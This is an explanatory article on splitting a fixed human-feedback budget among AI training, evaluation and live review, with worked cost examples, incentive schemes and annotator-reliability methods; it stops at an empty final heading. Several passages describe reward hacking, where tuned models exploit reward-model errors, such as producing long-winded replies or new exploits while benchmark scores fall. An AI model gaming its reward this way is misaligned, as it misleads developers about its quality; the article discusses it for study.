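# How to divide a fixed budget of human feedback among AI training, evaluation and live review

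## What human feedback is bought for, and the rule for dividing it

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of what an AI system produces, such as that an answer is wrong or that one of two answers is better. Companies buy these judgements to train a model, to measure how good it is, and to check individual cases while it is in use. All three uses are paid for from the same budget and often need the same few people, so somebody has to decide how much each one gets.

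A judgement is one person's paid assessment of one item, whatever its purpose. Annotators judge items for training or evaluation, and reviewers check live cases before or after the AI's output takes effect. The same person can be both.

Suppose a company sells network equipment and has an AI that answers customers' technical questions. Most of the answers are right, but a wrong one can take a customer's office offline for a day. The company employs four engineers who can tell the difference, and it has a fixed sum to spend on their time. An engineer can use an hour to compare pairs of AI answers to improve the next version of the model, mark a random sample of last week's answers to measure the error rate, or read doubtful answers before customers see them.

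The company is invented, but Airbnb has tried a similar arrangement. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 support agents compared two AI-written replies while serving customers. Each agent did this for about 11 cases a day on top of normal work, and the pilot covered more than 5,000 cases.

### How a comparison becomes training

The standard way to train on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a second model to them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the second one scores its answers highly.

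The basic form of feedback is the pairwise comparison, in which an engineer reads a customer's question and two AI answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A collection of these choices is called preference data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

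To turn choices into numbers, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score r, its reward, and that a wider gap between two scores makes the choice more predictable. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, makes this exact:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the engineer is equally likely to pick either. The chance of picking the higher-scoring answer is 73 per cent when the gap is 1, 88 per cent when it is 2 and 98 per cent when it is 4. The formula therefore allows for an engineer sometimes picking the worse answer, mostly when the scores are close.

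A reward model produces such scores for answers that nobody has judged. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the winner's and loser's scores apart, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given the opposite choice. The strength is 0.12 if the model already gave the engineer's pick an 88 per cent chance, and 0.73 if it gave the pick only 27 per cent.

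The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. An engineer who prefers A to B may think both are wrong, so a company can have thousands of comparisons and still not know how often its AI misleads customers.

In the last step the AI writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the AI drifts from its starting version. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the AI to the comparisons directly, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Buying judgements for training is attractive because a few thousand choices can shape every answer the AI gives afterwards. RLHF is now one part of a longer process.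 Lambert places it beside training on example answers and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. A program can check whether a router configuration loads, but people still have to judge whether the explanation would make sense to a tired office manager.

The reward model only approximates what people want. Liu and colleagues explain that an error that looks small on average can do large damage because tuning searches for high scores and can settle on exactly those answers that the reward model overrates. Developers call this reward hacking, and long-winded replies are a familiar result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a high reward score is not enough, and that developers must also test the finished system against human judgements they kept out of training.

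### Measuring the AI and checking it live

Evaluation usually means estimating an error rate or choosing between two models. To estimate an error rate, the company draws answers at random and an engineer marks each one right or wrong. If 20 out of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 10 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 14 per cent. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many judgements. To choose between two models, the company gives both the same questions and the engineer again makes pairwise comparisons, picking a winner for each question.

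Measuring an AI's error rate prevents harm only if the company acts on the result, for instance by holding back a worse version or keeping the AI away from a topic it handles badly.

Engineers are expensive, so developers often use another AI model, called an autorater, to judge outputs instead. An autorater costs less but makes errors. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a "weak rater" and corrects its ratings with a smaller number from a stronger, more expensive source, such as a person. Autoraters can also supply preference data for training or flag live answers that look doubtful.

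In live review, the AI drafts an answer, and if the draft looks risky it goes to an engineer instead of straight to the customer. This is called escalation, or deferral in the technical literature. Suppose a draft has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the engineer notices 70 per cent of wrong drafts (the catch rate), and a wrong answer costs $300 on average. Reading the draft then prevents 0.2 × 0.7 × $300 = $42 of expected harm. For a draft with a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, the same few minutes prevent $6.30. Review helps the current customer immediately, but it helps later customers only if somebody also feeds the correction back into training.

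### The equal-marginal-value rule

Write x_T, x_E and x_R for the dollars that go to training, evaluation and live review over a year, B for the budget, and H for the harm the company expects from wrong answers, also in dollars. The company's problem is to

minimise H(x_T, x_E, x_R), subject to x_T + x_E + x_R ≤ B, with no x below zero.

The marginal value of a use is how much the next dollar spent on it would reduce H. Suppose the next dollar would prevent $3 of harm in training and $5 in review. Moving a dollar from training to review would then reduce harm by about $2. The company should keep moving money until no move reduces H further. At that point, the uses that receive part of the money have equal marginal values. In calculus, one adds λ(x_T + x_E + x_R − B) to H and sets each derivative to zero, which gives −∂H/∂x = λ for every partly funded use. Economists apply the same rule to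 how a household divides its spending.

The number λ is the shadow price of the budget, meaning the harm that one extra dollar would prevent if the company spent it well. If the shadow price is above 1, the budget is too small, because another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team has $10,000 to divide between training and live review. Spending x_T dollars on training prevents harm worth 200√x_T, and spending x_R dollars on live review prevents harm worth 100√x_R, so both have diminishing returns.

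| Training / review | Harm prevented | Next dollar in training | Next dollar in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 / $5,000 | $21,213 | $1.41 | $0.71 |
| $8,000 / $2,000 | $22,361 | $1.12 | $1.12 |
| $9,000 / $1,000 | $22,136 | $1.05 | $1.58 |

The best split is $8,000 to $2,000, with a shadow price of $1.12. Under the equal split, the next dollar of review prevents only 71 cents' worth of harm. The equal split is still easy to defend if one looks only at the average, because its review money prevents $1.41 of harm per dollar. The table also shows that misplacing $3,000 reduces the benefit by about 5 per cent, so a company that gets the split roughly right gets most of the available benefit.

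Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) derive the rule for evaluation tasks in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*. In their model, a firm estimates many averages at once by combining AI predictions with human labels. The squared error of each estimate falls as A/n, where n is the number of human labels and A is the variation that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. One more label therefore cuts the error by about A/n², and its value per dollar is wA/(cn²), where w is the importance of the task and c is the price of a label. In their example, a harder survey question has A = 4 and an easier one has A = 1, with equal weights and prices and ten labels each. The next label is worth 0.04 on the harder question and 0.01 on the easier one, so it goes to the harder one. The two values are equal when the harder question has twice as many labels, although its A is four times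 as large.

All of this relies on diminishing returns. Returns clearly diminish in evaluation, where precision grows with the square root of the sample size, and in review if engineers read the riskiest drafts first. In training they may diminish very quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would increase it by only about 15 per cent. These experiments used a large reward model in place of people, so the curve for human choices may differ.

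The equality does not apply to a use whose first dollar is worth less than the shadow price, and that use should get nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out such a case for autoraters. Under the simplest version of their method, where every answer has the same chance of going to a person, the autorater is worth using only if its mean squared error is below a certain fraction of the variance in the human ratings. The fraction is the human price divided by the sum of both prices, so it is close to 1 when the autorater is cheap. For an AI that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, that variance is 0.09. An autorater that disagrees with the engineers on 10 per cent of answers has a mean squared error of 0.10, so it fails the test however cheap it is, and people should do all the rating.

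A use can also hit a ceiling while its marginal value is still high. The last row of the table fits a company whose engineers have time for only $1,000 of review. Spending is then limited by review capacity, the number of cases they can check without falling behind or becoming less careful, and the gap between $1.58 and $1.05 is the value per dollar of relaxing that limit. Start-up costs are a different problem. The company learns almost nothing from marking five answers, so the first few dollars of evaluation look worthless even though the first $1,000 might not be. In such cases the company has to compare whole plans with and without the use.

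### Why the rule is hard to apply

The company has to estimate its curves. It can guess how much harm an hour of review prevents, but it learns what new preference data was worth only after paying for the data and training again, and the data may be worth less than it hoped. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model on data aimed at the exploits they had already found. The AI they tuned against the retrained model found mostly different exploits. Its reward kept rising, while its score on a separate benchmark rose at first and then fell.

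A pilot study can estimate the returns, but it uses up budget, and a small one can mislead. Ye and colleagues instead update their estimate of where the next label should go after each new label. In simulations with 2,000 labels, this method came within 3.4 per cent of the best possible value of their error measure, compared with 36.4 per cent for an equal split. On a real survey of 68 questions the advantage was smaller, and the method needed at most 4.5 per cent fewer labels to match the equal split. Careful allocation helps most where tasks differ a lot in difficulty, importance or price.

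Feedback spent on one use also changes the value of feedback spent on the others. If training cuts the AI's error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, an engineer who reads 100 random drafts and catches 70 per cent of errors stops 3.5 errors instead of 7, which halves the marginal value of that review. Sometimes one judgement serves several uses. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues put 90 per cent of the agents' annotations into retraining and kept 10 per cent for evaluation. The agents made these annotations while answering real customers, so their time is hard to assign to a single use. But judgements collected for one use don't always suit another. If engineers see only the drafts that looked risky, the share they find wrong will overstate the AI's error rate.

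Most studies optimise a single use of human feedback, so they give limited help with dividing a budget among all three. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divides a training budget between example answers and preferences. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI-generated preference data at equal cost. Both papers cover only training, and the work on autoraters is limited to evaluation.

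*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) is a partial exception. It splits n human labels between training a model to predict people's answers and correcting the model's average afterwards. With s labels in training, the variance of the final estimate is (as^(−α) + b)/(n − s), where a and α describe how quickly the model improves and b describes where it stops improving. More training labels reduce the numerator, but they also reduce the denominator by leaving fewer labels for correction. The best s is the point where one more training label reduces both by the same percentage. If b is zero, training should get a share α/(α + 1) of the labels, which is a third when α is one half. If b is above zero, the share falls towards zero as n grows, because the model has less left to learn. On a set of wine reviews, the method matched the accuracy of a plain average of human ratings with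 about half as many labels. The formula doesn't cover live review, because the model is trained only to improve an estimate and no customer receives its answers.

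## Working out what a judgement costs

The network company cannot compare a dollar spent on training with a dollar spent on review until it knows how many judgements each buys. The hourly wage is not enough to work this out, because the company also pays for work it throws away. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid crowd workers (people who do small tasks online) to label whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, a particular person or nobody in particular. The labels cost $40.98 per hundred. Hartmann then dropped 23 of the 41 workers but had already paid all of them, so a hundred usable labels cost $93.33.

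Part of that jump came from Hartmann's choice to remove the workers who did worse than chance on items that needed extra context, and then keep only the better half of the remaining annotators. Seven local students from linguistics classes cost $68.75 per hundred labels, between the crowd's $40.98 before filtering and $93.33 after. The students were right 80.8 per cent of the time and the unfiltered crowd workers 68.5 per cent, though with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. The unfiltered crowd was cheaper per hundred correct labels, at $59.82 against the students' $85.13. But a buyer can't tell which labels are correct, so cost per usable label is the better measure.

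### A formula and two examples

The cost of one usable judgement is

(w × t / 60) × m × k / u + F / N

Here w is the hourly pay and t is the minutes per item. The platform's charges multiply the pay by m, and paid work on quality checks multiplies it again by k. u is the share of judgements the company keeps. F is the one-off cost of recruiting and training people, and N is the number of usable judgements they produce.

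*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a rate of $16 an hour for 35 crowd workers hired through Prolific to check legal evidence. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, companies pay a fee of 42.857 per cent on top of participants' earnings, and universities pay 33.3 per cent.

AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* advertises $80 to $90 an hour for a geophysicist to test AI models on mineral exploration data, which is a reasonable stand-in for a network engineer's pay. The employer is Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and had a gross margin of 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that the news site The Information took from a financial document and that 茄子 (2026) relays in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

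The other inputs are invented. The crowd worker needs 2 minutes per comparison, one item in ten is a test question, the company discards 20 per cent of the rest, and it spends $1,000 on preparation to get 5,000 usable judgements. The specialist needs 12 minutes, a colleague repeats one judgement in five as a check, and the company discards 10 per cent. It also pays each candidate for two hours of assessment and training, keeps half of them, and gets 100 usable judgements from each person it keeps.

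| Running cost per judgement | Crowd worker | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0.53 | $17.00 |
| With the platform's share | $0.76 | $25.37 |
| With quality checks | $0.85 | $30.45 |
| After discarding poor work | $1.06 | $33.83 |
| With recruitment and training | $1.26 | $38.91 |

The full cost is more than twice the pay in both cases. The specialist's judgement costs about 31 times as much as the crowd worker's. Hourly pay accounts for a factor of five and reading time for a factor of six, so shortening the task can save as much as hiring lower-paid people.

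Some platforms quote their share as a percentage of workers' pay and others as a percentage of the final price. Prolific adds 42.857 per cent to pay, which is 30 per cent of the final price. Mercor's share is 33 per cent of the final price, or about 49 per cent of pay.

Once the company has trained its annotators, it can't recover that money, so the equal-marginal-value rule should use only the cost of the next judgement, which is $1.06 or $33.83. The full cost matters when the company decides whether to start at all. In live review, if reading a draft takes 12 minutes and costs $25.37, the risky draft in the earlier example is worth reading because doing so prevents $42 of harm, but the safer draft isn't because reading it prevents only $6.30.

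### Published prices

Raghavendra and colleagues took two prices for human work from earlier papers and measured what the same kinds of data cost them when OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the labels. *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 to score a set of nine AI-written texts.

| Item | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference between two answers | $0.67 | 2024 | Lee and colleagues, cited by Raghavendra and colleagues |
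| Human-written example answer | $0.50–$1.00 | 2021 | Kiela and colleagues, cited by Raghavendra and colleagues |
| GPT-4o preference | $0.0011 | February 2025 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| GPT-4o example answer | $0.0023 | February 2025 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Crowd worker's pronoun label | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable | 2026 | Hartmann |
| Student's pronoun label | $0.69 | 2026 | Hartmann |
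| Expert's score for one text | $1.11 | 2026 | *RAVEL* |

Two experts scored each text for *RAVEL*, so a final score cost about $2.22. The human preference judgement cost roughly 600 times as much as the GPT-4o one. The price for a human-written answer is five years old and can only apply to short, simple answers. A specialist who needs half an hour to write a good explanation would cost about $63 at the rates in the worked example.

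### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Under a piece rate, the company pays a fixed sum per item. At 53 cents per comparison, someone who spends two minutes on each earns $16 an hour, while someone who clicks after 30 seconds earns $64. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but people can then earn more by working slowly. Prolific uses a piece rate but displays it as an hourly figure, dividing the buyer's fixed reward by the expected completion time. Mercor's contracts for professionals usually pay by the hour.

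Neither method pays for care directly. The annotator has to make the effort to concentrate, but the company gets the benefit and can't see how hard the annotator concentrated. Economists call this moral hazard. If pay is the same either way, the company will get less care than it would willingly have paid for. The problem is worse for preferences than for older labelling work, such as naming the object in a photograph. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, two people can honestly prefer different answers, so a disagreement doesn't prove carelessness. The company also can't judge an individual annotator by the quality of the finished model, because that is known too late and depends on too many people's work.

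*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as one who reads properly with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. Suppose careful readers would pick answer A 80 per cent of the time. At θ = 0.5, annotators pick it only 65 per cent of the time, so its lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 15. The company then needs at least four times as many judgements to establish with the same confidence that people prefer A.

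Liu and colleagues propose paying annotators a base wage, plus a bonus if they do well enough on n questions with known answers, hidden among the ordinary ones. Someone who is sure to pass can relax a little and still probably pass, so the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks only as 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 test questions to 100 cuts that loss by a factor of about 2.4. An ordinary statistical test, applied to people who don't react to it, improves much faster as questions are added. Their experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific compared kinds of test question and did not measure whether a bonus makes people more careful.

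Older experiments did vary the pay. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, had people on Amazon's task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, put traffic images in order and solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for good work raised quality if the bonus was large enough to notice and extra effort could improve the result. Extra effort can help someone check whether a router command works, but it probably won't help them choose the friendlier of two greetings. Prolific tells its customers that fair pay and realistic time limits improve data quality, but it earns a percentage of that pay, so a company should run a small trial before paying extra in the hope of better work.

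Another idea is to pay annotators for agreeing with each other, which needs no known answers. If the bonus depended only on agreement, two annotators could collect all of it by always choosing A. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed taking the rate at which two annotators agree on the same item and subtracting the rate at which their answers match on different items. Suppose A and B are each the better answer half the time and each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time. They agree on the same item with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and on different items with probability 0.5, so they score 0.18. Two annotators who always choose A score zero because both rates are 1, and two who guess also score zero because both rates are 0.5.

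Paying annotators for agreement under this scheme has a serious weakness for AI feedback. If both annotators always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is A half the time, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, far more than two careful readers. The same happens if both copy the same chatbot's choices. The scheme therefore works best alongside some test questions where the longer answer, or the chatbot's answer, is wrong.

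### When annotators use AI

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30 to 40 per cent of crowd workers used AI to produce text, and a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using it for open-ended questions.

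All of these rates concern written answers. Clicking A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators may have less reason to use AI for it, but it also leaves less evidence of AI use. The researchers who noticed AI use mostly relied on an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. Clicks provide only the timing, and a fast click may just mean that the annotator was careless.

If 34 per cent of the crowd worker's judgements in the worked example actually came from an AI, each genuine human judgement would cost $1.91 instead of $1.26. The damage to evaluation can be greater. Suppose an autorater approves every answer although 10 per cent are wrong, and the company hires people to measure how many errors it misses. If 30 per cent of their judgements are copied from the autorater and the rest are correct, the measured error rate is 7 per cent. Buying more judgements from the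 same people won't bring that figure closer to 10.

Copying doesn't always make a label less accurate. The best AI model labelled 94.5 per cent of Hartmann's pronouns correctly, compared with 86.2 per cent for a majority vote of the students and the crowd workers who had claimed expertise in English. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers repeated labelling tasks from published research and agreed with the human coders less than AI models did. Open use of AI can also help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), preference data that people prepared with AI assistance scored 87 and 77 per cent on two measures, against 81 and 76 per cent for people working alone. A company that wants correct answers may accept either copied or openly AI-assisted labels, though it should pay only the AI's price for work the AI did. A company that wants to know what people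 prefer, or where its autorater goes wrong, needs judgements that don't come from a similar model.

### The market for expert judgement in 2026

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known supplier at the cheap end of the market, closed for good on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). The closure also removed its workers from two other Amazon services, including one that companies used for human review of AI outputs. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reports that the service once connected more than 500,000 workers with tasks. The service's standard fee was 20 per cent of pay, less than half of what Prolific charges companies, so older cost figures from Mechanical Turk are too low for a budget today.

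The expensive end of the market is growing fast. 茄子 reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. In November its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the firm had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and argued that better models increase the demand for specialised knowledge. Foody has an interest in saying so, but the revenue growth is consistent with the claim. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the firm is also seeking customers among Chinese model developers.

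Advertised pay varies widely. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people with a degree and a few years' experience, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that civil rights attorneys were offered $400. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24. Such broad categories surely mix very different jobs, and people do not always earn the advertised rate. Still, a company that bases its budget on a single quoted rate could be wrong by a large factor.

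Prices may also change for reasons unrelated to pay. Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46 per cent next year. If that came entirely from charging more for the same work, work that pays the specialist $17.00 would cost the buyer $31.48 instead of $25.37. But Mercor attributes the expected rise to scale and a different mix of business. It has also bought a company that builds simulated software environments in which AI learns by attempting tasks. Some researchers expect such environments to replace part of human feedback.

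### Whether time or money runs out first

Money is usually the limit for skills that many people have. A developer that needs more lawyers can advertise a higher rate or go to another platform. When only a few people have the knowledge needed, the limit is their time. The network company's four engineers know its products, and a stranger with the same qualifications would need months to catch up. If each engineer can spare five hours a week, together they can make 100 judgements of 12 minutes each. At $85 an hour this costs $1,700. If the company has set aside $3,000, it cannot use the other $1,300 to buy more of their judgement that week.

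In this situation the company should compare uses of engineers' time by the harm they prevent per hour. Reading the risky drafts prevents $42 of harm every 12 minutes, or $210 an hour. If such drafts are waiting, an hour spent comparing answers for training costs the company $210 in harm it could have prevented, even though the payroll cost is $85.

The evidence on this question is indirect. *ImagenWorld* (2026) used 22 annotators, mostly graduate students, who judged AI-generated images at 30 to 90 seconds each. To limit fatigue, the researchers allowed each person at most 200 images a week, or five hours at the slowest pace, and the collection took two months. More money could have hired more students, but it would not have made anyone's sixth hour as careful as the first. A company can test whether money is its own limit by asking whether doubling the pay would bring in more usable hours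 this month.

### Signs that the estimate is wrong

The minutes per item are the estimate most likely to be wrong, because the person who guesses them usually knows the task too well. Prolific therefore calculates real hourly pay from the median time participants took. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports raising payments when its time estimates proved too short to give workers $12 an hour. In the crowd example, taking three minutes per comparison instead of two raises the cost from $1.26 to $1.79. Times far below the estimate are also a warning, because people who finish a two-minute comparison in 20 seconds have probably not read both answers.

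An estimate is suspect if it includes no discarded work or uses the same price for every item. Companies often send people the hardest cases, which take longer than the random sample used to time the task. To check its estimate, a company can add the cost of staff time to the last invoice and divide by the number of judgements it actually used. If the result is $60 and the plan assumed $39, the budget will buy about a third fewer judgements than planned.

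## Measuring how reliable each annotator is

Two annotators who charge the same price can differ greatly in how often they are right. Suppose three people mark each AI answer as right or wrong, and the company goes with the majority. Ana is correct 90 per cent of the time, Ben and Carl are each correct 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are correct on 32.4 per cent of answers, Ana and exactly one of the others on 43.2 per cent, and only Ben and Carl on 3.6 per cent. The majority is therefore correct 79.2 per cent of the time, so the company gets a worse result by paying for three judgements than it would by paying for Ana's alone.

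### Weighting votes by accuracy

A majority vote ignores who cast each vote, and Bayes' rule shows how to use that information. Let p be the chance that an annotator is correct, whichever answer is true. If the truth is yes, the annotator says yes with probability p, and if the truth is no, with probability 1 − p. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

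ln(odds of yes) = ln(prior odds) + the sum of ±ln(p/(1 − p)) over all votes

The sign is plus for a yes vote and minus for a no, so each vote's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.20 for Ana, 0.41 each for Ben and Carl, and zero for someone who tosses a coin. A person who is right 10 per cent of the time gets −2.20, because the opposite of their answer is right 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose Ana says yes, Ben and Carl say no, and the prior odds are even. The odds of yes are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4, so yes has probability 0.8, although the majority said no. If Ben and Carl had agreed with Ana, the probability would have been 0.95. It would take six people like Ben and Carl to overrule Ana, but their two votes still help the company see which answers need another look.

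The result also depends on the prior. If annotators are asked whether an answer is wrong, and 10 per cent of answers are, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The same three votes then give odds of 4 to 9, a probability of only 31 per cent.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The company rarely knows these accuracies in advance. It can't check the annotators against the right answers, because it is paying them to provide those answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate both the accuracies and the right answers from the pattern of agreement among annotators. In its example, five anaesthetists rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses this example.

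The Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator a table of error rates. Each row stands for a possible true label and lists the chances that the annotator will give each label to an item of that kind. A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between the rows. In a workshop talk, Ipeirotis (2011) showed the table of a worker who sorted websites and marked almost everything G, meaning suitable for all. The worker labelled 99.9 per cent of G sites correctly but only 0.8 per cent of X-rated ones. If nine sites in ten were G, the worker would be 90 per cent accurate, but the buyer would learn almost nothing from the labels. An annotator who approves every AI answer would look just as accurate if nine answers in ten were acceptable.

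Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have marked ten answers, and the company doesn't know how reliable any of them is. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote. It then alternates between estimating each annotator's error table as if the current labels were true and re-estimating the labels using those tables.

| Number of answers | Ana | Ben | Carl | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
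| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The majority marked six answers as right and four as wrong. Of the six right answers, Ana marked 5 as right, and Ben and Carl 4 each. Of the four wrong answers, Ana marked all 4 as wrong, Ben 3 and Carl 2. These fractions go into the error tables.

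Ana was outvoted on the answer in the fourth row. The chance that this answer is right and gets these labels is 0.6 × 1/6 × 4/6 × 4/6 = 0.044. The chance that it is wrong and gets them is 0.4 × 1 × 1/4 × 2/4 = 0.050. The probability that the answer is wrong is 0.050 / (0.044 + 0.050), or 53 per cent, so the algorithm now slightly favours Ana's label. It calculates this probability for every answer and then re-estimates the tables, counting this answer as 0.53 of a wrong one and 0.47 of a right one. After the second round, the probability that this answer is wrong is 63 per cent.

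Ten answers are far too few. One result is that Ana's estimated chance of approving a wrong answer is exactly zero, which is implausible. Pullin and colleagues report that the standard algorithm often produces such estimates, including in the 1979 data. To avoid this, they start each row of each table with eight imaginary judgements, 60 per cent of them correct. If the four wrong answers were known to be wrong, Ana's estimated chance of spotting one would then be (4 + 4.8)/(4 + 8) = 73 per cent instead of 100. A related version pulls each person's table towards the group average, which helps when some annotators have judged only a few items.

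The method also needs at least three annotators to estimate error rates from votes alone. Three people's yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, which gives seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: two error rates per person and the share of items whose true answer is yes. With two people there are three frequencies and five unknowns, so many sets of error rates fit equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to two AI classifiers. It took its starting estimates from 400 human labels. Without those labels or similar information, it could not have determined from the votes which classifier was better.

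Preference data needs a slightly different model, because comparing two close answers is harder than comparing a good answer with a terrible one. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common approach that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by each annotator's reliability, β. An annotator with β = 0.5 chooses as if every gap were half as wide, and one with β = 0 is guessing. A single β can mislead if someone is excellent on router settings but hopeless on billing, so newer versions let it vary by topic. A company can also use these reliability estimates to choose whom to ask about a comparison.

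### Test questions

Hidden test questions measure reliability more directly, but telling a good annotator from a fairly good one takes a surprising number of them. To separate a 90 per cent annotator from an 80 per cent one, with a 5 per cent risk of misjudging either, the company needs about

n = (1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 133

questions, with a pass mark of roughly 86 per cent. At the earlier prices for pay and the platform's share, 133 answers cost $101 for a crowd worker and $3,374 for a specialist, who would spend more than 26 hours on them. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 17, 13 per cent of the better annotators would fail and 41 per cent of the weaker ones would pass. Catching someone who guesses is much cheaper. The same formula gives 11 questions for telling 90 per cent from 50 per cent.

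The company needs fewer test questions if it only wants to weight people's votes. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) worked out how many of an annotator's ℓ answers should go to test questions for the combined result to be most accurate. If the company scores people on test questions alone, the best number is about √ℓ, or 20 out of 400. Rough weights are good enough because errors in different people's weights partly cancel. If the company also learns from how annotators agree on ordinary items, as Dawid and Skene do, the best number is about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of items. With 10,000 items, that is 4 out of 400. The derivation is for numerical estimates such as prices, so it is only a guide for yes-or-no judgements. The smaller number also depends on the statistical model being right, and Liu, Steyvers and Ihler warn that the method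 may perform poorly when it isn't.

Practitioners tend to use more test questions. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a recommendation that they make up 10 to 20 per cent of a job, and its own test set mixed yes and no answers so that nobody could pass by always clicking the same button. The company also has to keep writing new test questions because, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can collectively identify a small set of them in a large batch and take extra care only on those. The platform behind *SemStyle* (2018), a study of AI-written image captions, therefore never showed a worker the same test question twice, so the supply of test questions limited how much work each person could do.

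Good test questions have a clear answer but look like all the others. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest taking the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident and having experts filter them. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model's preference matched the human choice in more than 90 per cent of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most confident. In their experiment, annotators who got all of these test questions right also did better on the ordinary ones than annotators who missed any. This difference was larger than with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". But questions on which a reward model is very confident are probably easy for people too, so they show who is paying attention but may not separate an expert from a careful amateur.

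### Karger, Oh and Shah's result

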